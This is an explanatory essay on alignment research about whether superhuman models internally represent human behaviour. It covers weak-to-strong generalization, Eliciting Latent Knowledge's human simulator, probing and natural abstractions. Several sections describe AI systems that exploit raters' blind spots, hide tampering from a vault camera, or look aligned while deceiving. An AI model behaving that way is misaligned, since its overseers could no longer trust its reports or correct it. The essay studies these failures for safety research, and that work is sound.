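# Whether superhuman AI models represent human behaviour internally, and what this means for alignment

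## What the assumption says and how it can be tested

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most of it today relies on human raters, who score a model's outputs, and training then makes the highly scored behaviour more common. This method weakens once the model outperforms the raters at a task, because they can no longer reliably tell good output from bad. Researchers call such a model superhuman. The term depends on the task and on the people supervising the model, so a model can be superhuman at one task and mediocre at another.

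In December 2023, a team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which reports experiments on how people might train superhuman models. The team listed the ways their experiments differed from the real problem. They called one of these differences "imitation saliency" and wrote: "Future superhuman models will likely have salient representations of human behaviors".

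Language models learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. A model that does this extremely well probably has a good internal representation of how people think and what mistakes they make. Suppose people then train it to check computer code by marking each program safe or unsafe, but they miss the same subtle flaw every time. The model could learn to recognise safe code, or it could learn to predict what the markers would say. Only the second would match every mark, including the wrong ones. If the model already represents human behaviour in a form that is easy to use, training may lead it to predict the markers. Theorists call the result a human simulator, a model that answers as a person would even where it could do better. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), an announcement for general readers, says that future models may imitate human errors more easily than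 today's strong models imitate the errors of weak ones.

### Four claims that run together

Discussions of that sentence tend to mix up four claims, one of which is not in it at all:

- A superhuman model can predict what people do and say.
- It holds an internal representation of human behaviour, which is more than getting the predictions right.
- This representation is salient, meaning that training or a search through the model's internals picks it out more readily than rival concepts.
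- The model also represents what people want, in a form that extends to cases people cannot judge.

Chess illustrates the differences. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on data that included games between players rated 1800 or higher, which is good club standard. As Burns and colleagues point out, such records contain the moves people played, not the best moves available. A model can learn from them that a player of this strength will probably take a certain pawn. It may or may not also form an internal estimate of the player's strength, and if it does, later training may or may not make use of that estimate. Either way, the model may not represent the player's goal of winning well enough to find the winning move in a position that baffles grandmasters. Human supervisors, like chess players, sometimes make mistakes that work against what they want, so their behaviour is not always a reliable guide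 to their goals.

Burns and colleagues do not always separate these claims. They first describe imitation saliency briefly, in terms of salient representations, and later at more length, in terms of future models being very good at predicting what people will think and say. Getting from prediction to salient representation takes two further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

Prediction, representation and salience can together make a supervisor's mistakes easy for a model to learn. A representation of what people want could instead help alignment. If a model already has one, the supervisor only has to elicit it, and labels full of errors may be good enough for that. Burns and colleagues hold both views in one paper. They argue that a model that can generate complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. An appendix on OpenAI's alignment plan lists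 the assumption that "the concepts we care about are natural to future AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system at or above human level across most tasks). The two views are compatible because a model could represent both what its supervisors would say and what they want. The question would then be which of the two representations training elicits.

According to the appendix, the hope holds only if a concept such as honesty extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands, and is natural enough to the model that someone can draw it out. A model that tracked human approval only in cases people can judge would not meet these requirements. Burns and colleagues add that they do not take their assumptions to be valid by default. Later work has often been less careful. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes research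 in this area as typically assuming that strong models already represent the relevant tasks well.

### Representations, probes and steering

A language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The numbers in between are its activations, and an internal representation is a pattern in them that carries information about something. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a classic case from 2017. Researchers found a single unit, in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, though nobody had trained the network to track this. Presumably happy and angry reviewers continue their reviews differently, so estimating the writer's mood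 helps predict the next character.

Good predictions do not prove that such a pattern exists. Li and colleagues note that a program with a table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but that it would be unhelpful to say it had a model of the game. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) makes the same point with a driver who has to fetch her children from an unfamiliar starting point. If she reaches them, she may have a map, or she may have tried every road or turned right at every corner. Failing to arrive would not show that she lacked a map either, since roadworks might have stopped her.

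The philosopher Yetman defines representation strictly. He holds that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Machine-learning researchers usually require much less, so it matters a great deal which tests they have run.

The most common test is the linear probe. Researchers run many inputs through the model, record the activations z for each, and fit a weighted sum w·z + b that predicts some label, such as whether the input was in English or French. If the sum predicts the label well on new inputs, the activations contained that information. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one might compute the label itself.

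Even a simple probe can detect the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann probed a LLaMA model for the truth of statements and got accuracies between 72% and 97%. On negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably found something that merely correlated with truth in the original data. Probing for human beliefs raises a difficult version of this problem. On questions that people get right, "this is true" and "people believe this" are the same label, so only questions that people get wrong can distinguish the two.

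*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A variable is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on data similar to the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still reads it correctly after researchers alter the part of the input on which the variable depends. Neither result establishes that the model uses the variable. Researchers test this by steering, which means shifting the model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, from z to z + αw for some strength α, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) classifies steering as a causal intervention because it changes a particular variable in a controlled way and has predictable effects downstream.

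*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading plus steering as a strictly stronger test than either alone, since a readable pattern may sit in the activations without affecting the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers broke a truth probe into smaller features and switched off sets of them. The features that best matched the probe were a poor guide to what drove the model's behaviour. Switching off features chosen for both their match with the probe and how active they were flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as choosing by match alone.

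### Salience and elicitation

Salience is the vaguest term in the sentence, and much of the sentence's meaning depends on it. Burns and colleagues list "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their questions for future research. They suggest it could be measured by how well a linear probe can recover a task. On a subset of their language tasks, probes fitted with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% when the whole model was retrained on correct labels. So most of these tasks were not fully linear in the model's final layer, though a good part of each was.

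EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the OpenAI experiments on openly available models, compares salience to a prior in Bayesian statistics, that is, a leaning that exists before any labels arrive. Written out, the idea is:

P(imitation | labels) / P(truth | labels) = [P(labels | imitation) / P(labels | truth)] × [P(imitation) / P(truth)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better imitation of the supervisor fits the labels than the truth does. It rises with every predictable error the supervisor makes. The second ratio is the leaning. A student ends up better than its supervisor when its leaning towards the truth outweighs the better fit of imitation. Imitation saliency is the fear that superhuman models will lean towards imitation instead. Nobody computes these quantities for a real network, so the formula is only a way of thinking, but it shows that salience is a comparison.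 Besides learning whether a model represents human behaviour saliently, one needs to learn how salient the truth is.

A more hands-on approach is to search for a concept without labels and see which concept is found. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt specified factual correctness, most methods picked out political leaning instead.

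Salience also depends on the question. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two poems was better, and counted the one that mentioned the sun as the correct answer. Their label-free method did no better than guessing. A language model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing connects the word with the quality of a poem.

The poem task was an attempt at elicitation that was meant to fail. Elicitation means getting a model to use or report something it already represents, without teaching it anything new. Asking the model is not always enough. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a probe on a model's activations recovered information about which words a speaker had stressed, beyond what could be inferred from the words themselves, but the model did not report that information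 when researchers prompted it for the stressed words. According to the study, a successful probe does not imply that the model has a concept of emphasis or can use one when it writes.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment they could run in 2023, so they replaced the human supervisor with a weak model. They trained a small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, and another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. When the student outperforms the small model that supervised it, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses this design as the starting point for a mathematical analysis of how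 students can outperform their teachers.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the supervisor's performance, "weak-to-strong" is the student's, and "strong ceiling" is the performance of the copy trained on correct labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as that copy despite learning from bad labels. EleutherAI notes that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would score 0. A student could also score 0 by making as many mistakes as its supervisor, but on different examples.

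In one experiment with images, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly named the object in a picture 56.6% of the time. The student was a linear probe on the activations of DINO, a newer vision model trained on unlabelled pictures. Trained on AlexNet's guesses for 40,000 images, the student scored 60.7% on 10,000 others. With correct labels, it scored 63.7%. PGR was therefore (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%.

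With a stronger version of DINO, the student reached 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. This student was more accurate than the earlier one but had a lower PGR, because PGR measures how much of its ability a model keeps under poor supervision, not how good its answers are. PGR also requires correct labels to compute the ceiling, and these would not exist for a task that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues accept this limitation so that the research can be done now.

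"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also acknowledges that using small models as a stand-in for human supervisors may mislead. The strong models had read a great deal of human writing but had much less practice predicting small language models, so imitating the supervisor was probably harder for them than imitating people will be for a superhuman model. Many of the language tasks had also probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which makes the right answers easier to elicit. The image experiment avoids this second problem because DINO was trained without labels.

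### What each kind of evidence can show

Models are already superhuman at some tasks. In 2025, Wen and colleagues tested one such task, telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators got about 60% right. A pretrained model reached 80% with Wen and colleagues' method, which uses no human labels, and training on correct labels gave the same accuracy. Models have improved a great deal since then.

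That is still far from a model that outperforms its supervisors at nearly everything, and there are several kinds of evidence about such a model. Theoretical arguments can establish that a failure is possible and what it would depend on, but not how likely it is. Experiments on current models test analogies to this case. Burns and colleagues count a set-up as analogous if its results do not rest on assumptions that will break down later. Researchers can sometimes test a doubtful assumption by deliberately breaking it. When the OpenAI team put the weak model's label in every prompt, making imitation trivial, the student's advantage over its supervisor almost disappeared. This shows what trivially easy imitation does to the method, but not how easily a superhuman model would imitate people. Probing, steering and comparisons with human minds and brains reveal what today's networks contain, and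 trends across model sizes give some hint of what larger ones will contain. No study has yet observed a broadly superhuman model, so each of these results bears on the OpenAI sentence only to the extent that future models resemble present ones.

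## Theory: why a model might imitate its supervisor

The worry about imitation is older than OpenAI's name for it. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting models to disclose what they have worked out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the terms "human simulator" and "direct translator" in the report, and tried to find a training method that would reliably produce the translator.

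### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of a vault that guards a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for its owners to run, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor network, which takes the footage so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People watch predicted videos and mark the ones that look good. Another model learns to predict their marks, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos score well.

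The owners see only the video, so some of these plans will look good to them without keeping the diamond safe. For example, the search may find actions that let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent somewhere in its activations that the camera no longer shows the room.

To find out what the predictor knows, Christiano and his co-authors attach a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can label the cases that matter most, so people train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and ask only questions they can answer with confidence. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans they can't follow.

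Two quite different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's own conclusions into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator looks only at the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer. With z for the predictor's internal state and v(z) for the video it predicts:

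direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v(z), actions)

T stands for translation and H for human reasoning from the evidence. In every training case people could tell what had happened, so T and H give the same answers, with zero error. They differ only when the camera footage is misleading enough to fool people. A model using T then answers that the diamond is gone, while one using H answers that it is safe. Since people supplied the labels, H also describes how the training data was produced, so a single labelling mistake is enough to make H fit the data better than T.

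### Errors that a model can learn

Suppose the people in the earlier example, who mark programs as safe or unsafe, get 900 of 1,000 programs right. The other 100 have a flaw in the timing of two operations, which the markers never notice, so they mark all 100 safe. The truthful rule, "unsafe if the program has a flaw", disagrees with 100 labels, while the imitating rule, "unsafe if the program has a flaw other than a timing flaw", disagrees with none, so training favours the imitating rule.

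This advantage can be measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices it takes to write something down. A truthful rule that allows for a 10% chance of a wrong label needs about 0.47 further bits per label to account for the data, or 469 bits for all 1,000, while the imitating rule needs almost none. Training would therefore favour the truthful rule only if it were at least 469 bits simpler than the imitating one. With 10,000 labels and the same blind spot, it would have to be 4,690 bits simpler. If people keep adding labels with the same mistake, the imitating rule's advantage will eventually exceed any fixed preference for the truthful one.

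Now suppose that the 100 errors are random slips. Nothing about a program predicts whether its label is wrong, so a model cannot learn a rule for the errors. It could memorise them, but listing which 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 464 bits, nearly as many as memorising them would save, and the list does not help predict the label of a new program. The best way to predict a marker's label is then to predict the correct one, allowing a 10% chance of a slip.

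The online discussion *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* makes the same argument: when labels contain predictable errors, a policy that responds to them strategically gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. It also gives a reason for a model to learn how a person thinks even when every label is correct. A true answer can be worded in many ways, and a model trained to reproduce a person's text has to predict which wording that person would choose. This probably takes a fairly good understanding of the person's thinking.

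One remedy, suggested by Christiano and colleagues, is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, rather than require exact imitation. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, and recheck the few labels that influence the reporter most. They think that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. They consider labelling errors more manageable than the problem that remains when the labels are perfect.

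### Why data, simplicity and speed may not favour honesty

With perfect labels, the translator and the simulator score equally well, so the outcome depends on which one the training method favours. To study this, the three researchers play a game. One side proposes a training method, and the other looks for any plausible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The method loses if it fails in one such situation, however unlikely. The researchers usually assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a different Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities.

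The natural first step is to collect more informative data. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, tries to fool the viewers and then supplies the labels. The operator exploits one of perhaps a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, while a viewer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this viewer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

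AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would make the person whom the reporter imitates better informed. But a gap may remain between what that person knows and what the predictor has learned, because training a neural network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any science people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. People could even adopt the predictor's model of the world in place of their own, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they would not know how to label anything.

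Simplicity seems more promising, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a definition for each concept. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. They imagine people in this world who see only rough cell counts and think in terms of objects, each of which is a pattern of cells. As the patterns get bigger, the translator's definitions grow in proportion to the number of cells. A description of how people expect the objects to behave grows more slowly, so beyond some size the simulator may be simpler.

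Selecting for speed raises a similar difficulty. The simulator has to reason from the evidence each time, while the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But in a predictor with 10^13 variables, looking up an answer may take longer than reasoning like a person. The three researchers think this counterexample leaves more hope than the others, because well-chosen hard questions might make simulation too slow to compete.

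"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising the reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor must work out where the diamond is before it can predict what the camera will show, so a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge should be able to answer earlier than one that imitates a human. This can fail if a thief first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor may then establish that people will see nothing wrong before it establishes whether the theft happens. The penalty would encourage the reporter to answer "safe" at that point, before the predictor has worked out whether the diamond is stolen.

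Comparing answers across many cases might also help distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose a harmless-looking step in the vault's plan has a 49% chance of making the camera show an untouched diamond whatever happens, and the vault has an independent 1% chance of stopping the thief. People do not know what the step does. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected for independent events. The human simulator gives the answers a person would infer from the video, which shows a safe diamond in about half of all cases. A person finds the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It reports both in only 0.5%, compared with the 6% expected if the reports were independent, because either explanation alone accounts for the video.

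A correlation like that could expose a simulator. A more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to hide the correlation, but this would take extra computation. Christiano and colleagues think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honesty a large advantage.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals from outsiders. It received 197 and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*, which groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples to them. Some proposals would reward reporters for answering differently about situations that look identical on camera, as a translator would. A simulator can do this too, by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Other proposals would test whether a reporter's activations help a second model predict human behaviour, since a simulator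 must contain a model of people, but a simulator whose workings were deliberately scrambled would pass this test. For interpretability, this means that failing to find a model of people inside a network does not prove that there is none.

These arguments all concern the worst case. They show that particular training methods could produce a human simulator, but not how often this would happen. Christiano put the chance of solving the worst-case problem at perhaps 50%.

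### When the predictor already contains a model of people

A predictor that forecasts human behaviour well already has a model of human reasoning, so the simulator may not need to build its own, as the argument so far has assumed. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the reporter would reuse the predictor's model, and almost inevitable if the two are trained together. The simulator would then need little more than a pointer to that model. This is why, in theory, it matters whether superhuman models have salient representations of human behaviour.

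Christiano had earlier illustrated the effect with made-up numbers. Suppose a model of the world, including the people in it, takes a trillion bits. Reporting what a labeller would say might take 1,000 more bits, while answering honestly might take 10,000 more, because the model has to specify how its own concepts correspond to all the words of a natural language. Imitation would then need 9,000 fewer bits than honesty, even if the labellers made no mistakes. The 469 bits from the 100 timing flaws are small by comparison.

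He also noticed that some of the 10,000 bits are redundant, since the people inside the world model already know how to use words. He therefore proposed training an honest output and an imitating output side by side and requiring them to agree on questions that people answer reliably. Very few possible models of people would satisfy this requirement, so it provides much of the information needed to specify the right one, which can offset the extra bits the honest output needs. Christiano thought this could at best cancel the imitating output's initial advantage. A follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to fix some of them.

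*Eliciting latent knowledge* puts little weight on reuse because a simulator might beat the translator even if it has to build its own model of people. A salient representation of human behaviour makes imitation easier, but removing it would not make a model honest.

The figure of 10,000 bits also depends on the assumption that the model's conclusions are not yet connected to language. If a model already represents whether a given sentence is true, extracting that may be about as easy as extracting what a person would say.

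### The case for a few truth-like features

Collin Burns, later the first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong generalization paper, argued in December 2022 that superhuman language models will probably represent human behaviour internally. He had just helped to develop contrast-consistent search, a method for finding, without labels, a feature in a model's activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

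Many features could pass that test. Burns calls them "truth-like", and they include both what the model believes and what a human would say. He expected a superhuman model to represent only a few of them consistently. It may often be useful for a model to track whether a sentence is true and whether people think it is true, but seldom whether Bill Gates thinks so. If a search can list all the candidates, choosing among n of them takes log₂ n bits of information. Burns expected to need one to three bits, enough for two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would probably make little difference.

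He had three worries about this plan. One was that his search method was not yet reliable, but he expected ordinary experimental work to fix this.

Another concern was that a superhuman model might not connect what it knows to sentences. MuZero, a program that plays board games at a superhuman level, has concepts that are not linked to any words. Burns answered with a thought experiment in which a language model receives a list of questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. If the model can work out the answer, it should give it, because a correct answer is the most likely continuation of the list. To do so it has to represent what is true, much as a model that predicts reviews benefits from representing the reviewer's mood. Burns thought that if this did not happen by default, different prompts or small changes to training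 could probably bring it about.

He still worried that the search would find what a human would say instead of what the model believes. He proposed telling the two apart with questions that only a superhuman model can answer. A feature for human opinion should stay near 50/50 on these questions, while a feature for the model's own belief should be confident. He also discussed a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say. He suggested that such a simulated liar would have to keep track of its lies, so the lies should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones.

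The list might not be short, because language models learn from writers who disagree. Predicting each writer well may require tracking what doctors, partisans or conspiracy theorists take to be true, so there could be hundreds of such features. Choosing among hundreds still takes fewer than ten bits, so the number alone does not defeat the argument. But the search has to find every candidate, and someone needs a trustworthy way to reject each wrong one. A wrong candidate can come first, as when the methods that looked for factual correctness in PolitiFact statements picked out political leaning instead.

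Burns's way of telling human opinion from the model's belief has a bigger problem, which is that people are often confident when they are wrong. A simulated person who sees the diamond on its pedestal through the vault's camera is sure it is there. The person's answers are also consistent, because they will deny that the diamond is missing. A feature for human opinion would therefore pass as the model's own belief in the situation that *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes. The test works better on questions that people know they can't answer, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true.

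Replying to Burns, Christiano agreed that a superhuman model would represent the truth in some sense, but thought the important question was whether reporting it would be simpler than working out which answer scores best in training. He thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time after models passed human level. Burns put his version of the hypothesis at 75–80%, though most of that confidence depended on being able to adjust the model's prompts or training. These are guesses, and experiments at the time could do little to improve them. Burns suspected that the language models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would call true and had no separate feature for their own beliefs.

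### Using a model of people to correct their mistakes

A good model of people could also help people supervise AI. When an evaluator gives a high mark because of a false belief, the mark still carries information about what the evaluator wants, if someone can work out what the belief was. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical theory. One of its examples is an experiment from 2017 in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it good marks when the hand was only in front of the ball. Using these marks directly would reward the AI for putting the hand there, but someone who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could credit the marks to grasping instead.

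In the theory, a list of numbers describes each piece of the AI's work, one number for each feature that people care about. Let λ be the features that the work really has, ε the features that the evaluator believes it has, and R the value that the evaluator places on each feature. Then:

true value = λ · R

evaluator's mark = ε · R

R is unknown, but one can work it out from the known marks and a model of the evaluator's beliefs, then use it to calculate the true values.

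For example, computer code could be described by four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. If a block of code is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, its actual features are λ = (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator believes they are ε = (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator sees no vulnerability in any other block either, the first number in every ε is 0. The marks then contain no information about how the evaluator feels about vulnerabilities, and a learner could end up with a reward that favours them.

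Lang and Forré show that adding one more block can fix this, as long as the evaluator notices that block's vulnerability, so that ε = (1, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the evaluator gives 3 to the block whose flaw it missed and −2 to the one whose flaw it noticed. It believes the first block is valid code with no vulnerability, so validity is worth 3 and a vulnerability is worth −2 − 3 = −5. The corrected value of the first block is therefore 3 − 5 = −2. Without the belief model, a learner would see two blocks with the same real features but contradictory scores.

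Feedback remains ambiguous whenever some change to R would alter the true values but none of the marks. Lang and Forré write this ambiguity as Λ(ker ℰ ∩ 𝒱), where 𝒱 is the set of rewards considered possible in advance, ker ℰ is the set of changes to R that leave every mark the same, and Λ converts those changes into differences in true value. The ambiguity disappears if the real features of everything the AI might do are weighted sums of the beliefs that evaluators form about the examples they see. Prior knowledge about R can sometimes fill a gap. Otherwise, evaluators can miss a kind of flaw most of the time, but they must sometimes notice it and distinguish it from other features. An attack on the vault that relies on unknown physics would not meet this condition if nobody ever recognised one.

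Nobody can write down everything a real evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré suggest taking the beliefs from a large AI model. The activations of the ordinary version would serve as λ. For ε they would use a version that represents the work as an evaluator would, perhaps one prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable one. They would train a linear probe on the evaluator-like version to predict people's marks, then apply the same probe to the ordinary version to score the AI's work.

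The proposal describes reproducing an evaluator's beliefs as its most speculative step. A model can imitate a person in its writing, but it is unclear whether its activations change to match. If the evaluator-like copy still represents a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, the probe will find vulnerabilities in code with high marks and may learn to reward them.

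## Theory: whether a powerful learner would form the concept of human values

Lang and Forré's method works only if a model's activations contain the features that people care about. That is easy to believe of a security flaw in a program, but harder to believe of human values as a whole, which nobody has managed to define and which evolution put together piecemeal. The best-known argument that a model would learn them anyway is John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asks what would happen if developers kept scaling up neural networks and using whatever seemed to work. He gives about a 10% chance that the resulting AI would be aligned.

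### Natural abstractions

Wentworth imagines a computer that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they do, so it must contain all the information about their values. But an engineer who wanted to give those values to another AI as a goal could not copy them directly, because no variable in the simulation represents them. The engineer would first have to work out which arrangements of molecules amount to valuing something. Wentworth thinks this is the hard part, and that accurate predictions are not enough to solve it.

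The same goes for trees. A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree". But neural networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron, or a direction in the activations of a few neurons, that responds to trees. This happens across various designs and datasets, which suggests that the explanation lies partly in trees themselves.

Most facts about a tree make no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise in between drowns them out. The exact position of each molecule is like this. A few facts, such as the tree's size and location, do matter at a distance. Let X be the complete state of the tree, Y anything far from it, and f(X) a short summary of X. The summary is a natural abstraction if, for almost any choice of Y,

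P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows the summary then gains almost nothing by also learning about the molecules. A network has limited capacity, so it does better to keep f(X) and discard the rest. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learning systems, including brains, will arrive at similar concepts for this reason.

A long review of the essay accepts most of this but adds that the concepts a learner forms depend partly on the learner itself. Brains and image-recognition networks both favour patterns that recur, that stay in one region of space and time, and that consist of smaller patterns close together. The reviewer also considers naturalness a matter of degree. For example, people can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would hardly ever occur to them.

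### The things people value and the valuing

Wentworth argues that human values can be natural in this sense even if they seem messy. Trees are biologically messy too, but "tree" is a natural concept because it includes only the information about trees that is relevant to other parts of the world. He thinks "human" is natural in the same way, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. In the essay, he gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a simple representation of human values.

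His comments narrow this claim considerably. He says almost everyone he has talked to about the essay missed the distinction between human values and their inputs, which are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He is pretty confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less confident about the values themselves, because cultures differ more over what matters than over what counts as a tree. He later wrote that the 70% had been for the inputs, and that he would now say at least 85%. The essay attaches the 70% to human values, so quoting it can make him seem more optimistic than he is.

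Natural inputs would still help, because a model that already has concepts of children, pain and promises would need to learn from its supervisor only how people weigh them. Another reviewer says, in terms of learning theory, that the number of labels a model needs depends on how complicated the labelling rule is, given what the model has already learned from unlabelled data. Natural abstractions can reduce this number but not to zero, and the remaining labels can still mislead the model.

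The phrase "human values" is also ambiguous. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. The first reviewer doubts that this is a natural concept, and says he could look at ten examples of it without recognising what they were. The phrase could also have its ordinary meaning, which a model trained on human language would certainly learn. The natural abstraction hypothesis isn't needed to explain that. But ordinary talk about values is full of contradictions and showing off, and the reviewer would not want to live with an AI that maximised human values in this sense.

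### From a representation to a goal

Suppose a network has a simple representation of human values, and developers then train it on data about what people want, such as raters' scores. Any such data is only a proxy for values, and a network that learned the proxy exactly would learn the raters' mistakes. Wentworth hopes the data will be too poor for the network to learn the proxy that precisely. The network already has a concept that fits the scores fairly well, so it may use this concept and never learn to model the raters, even though that would fit better.

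For this to work, the data has to be good enough to pick out human values, but not so good that it reveals how the raters produced it. Wentworth says that there may be no data that meets both conditions.

The earlier example of markers who miss timing flaws, where imitation saves about 0.47 bits per label, gives a rough idea of the window's size. If a model of the raters takes 1,000 more bits to specify than human values do, imitation becomes the better explanation after about 2,100 labels. If it takes only 50 more bits, because the network already represents people like the raters in an easily usable form, about 110 labels are enough. If it takes fewer bits than human values, there is no window. Random errors on top of the predictable ones would widen the window by making the pattern harder to detect. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how imitation saliency threatens Wentworth's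 argument, because the window closes sooner when the network represents its raters better.

Wentworth expects most objectives that people use in practice to fail, since even a little data would distinguish them from human values. Developers could try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to behave well. But that would select for AIs that look aligned, so he considers deception the most likely failure, whether or not the AI has anything like an intention to deceive.

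He puts the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%. Multiplying this by 70% gives 7–14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He halves the overall figure for the long term, because people would have to rely on the AI to align its successors without being sure that it was aligned itself. If the AI were aligned, he thinks the outcome would be about as good as possible, because it would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and small errors would not grow from one generation of AI to the next.

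### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for over two decades. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he lists reasons to expect disaster. Item 33 is that an AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He still thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

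In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this question accounts for most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. If human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's own, nobody can give it human values as a goal. Instructions are unreliable too, because the words in them will refer to something else once the AI is in unfamiliar situations. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around might replace them with something that needs fewer resources and fits its own idea of a human. Wentworth says a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

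Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is milder than item 33. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts related to action, and the least in those he calls reflective, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI to which nothing like effort applies may have no concept of "easy to understand", and may instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter points out that many of them concern people's own experiences, such as pain and delight, or control over their own futures.

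The two men therefore disagree less than item 33 suggests. Both expect an AI to share many human concepts of the physical world but are less sure about values.

A good reply to the point about reflective concepts is that an AI has to model what people are like inside to predict them, whatever the AI itself is like inside. One commenter expects any efficient model of human behaviour to include human values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people as if they pursue goals takes little computation. The model may even represent what people are trying and failing to say about their values, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. If so, a model that predicts its supervisors' errors well would probably also represent what they were aiming at. However, the commenter sees little reason to expect the AI's own goals to resemble these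 representations.

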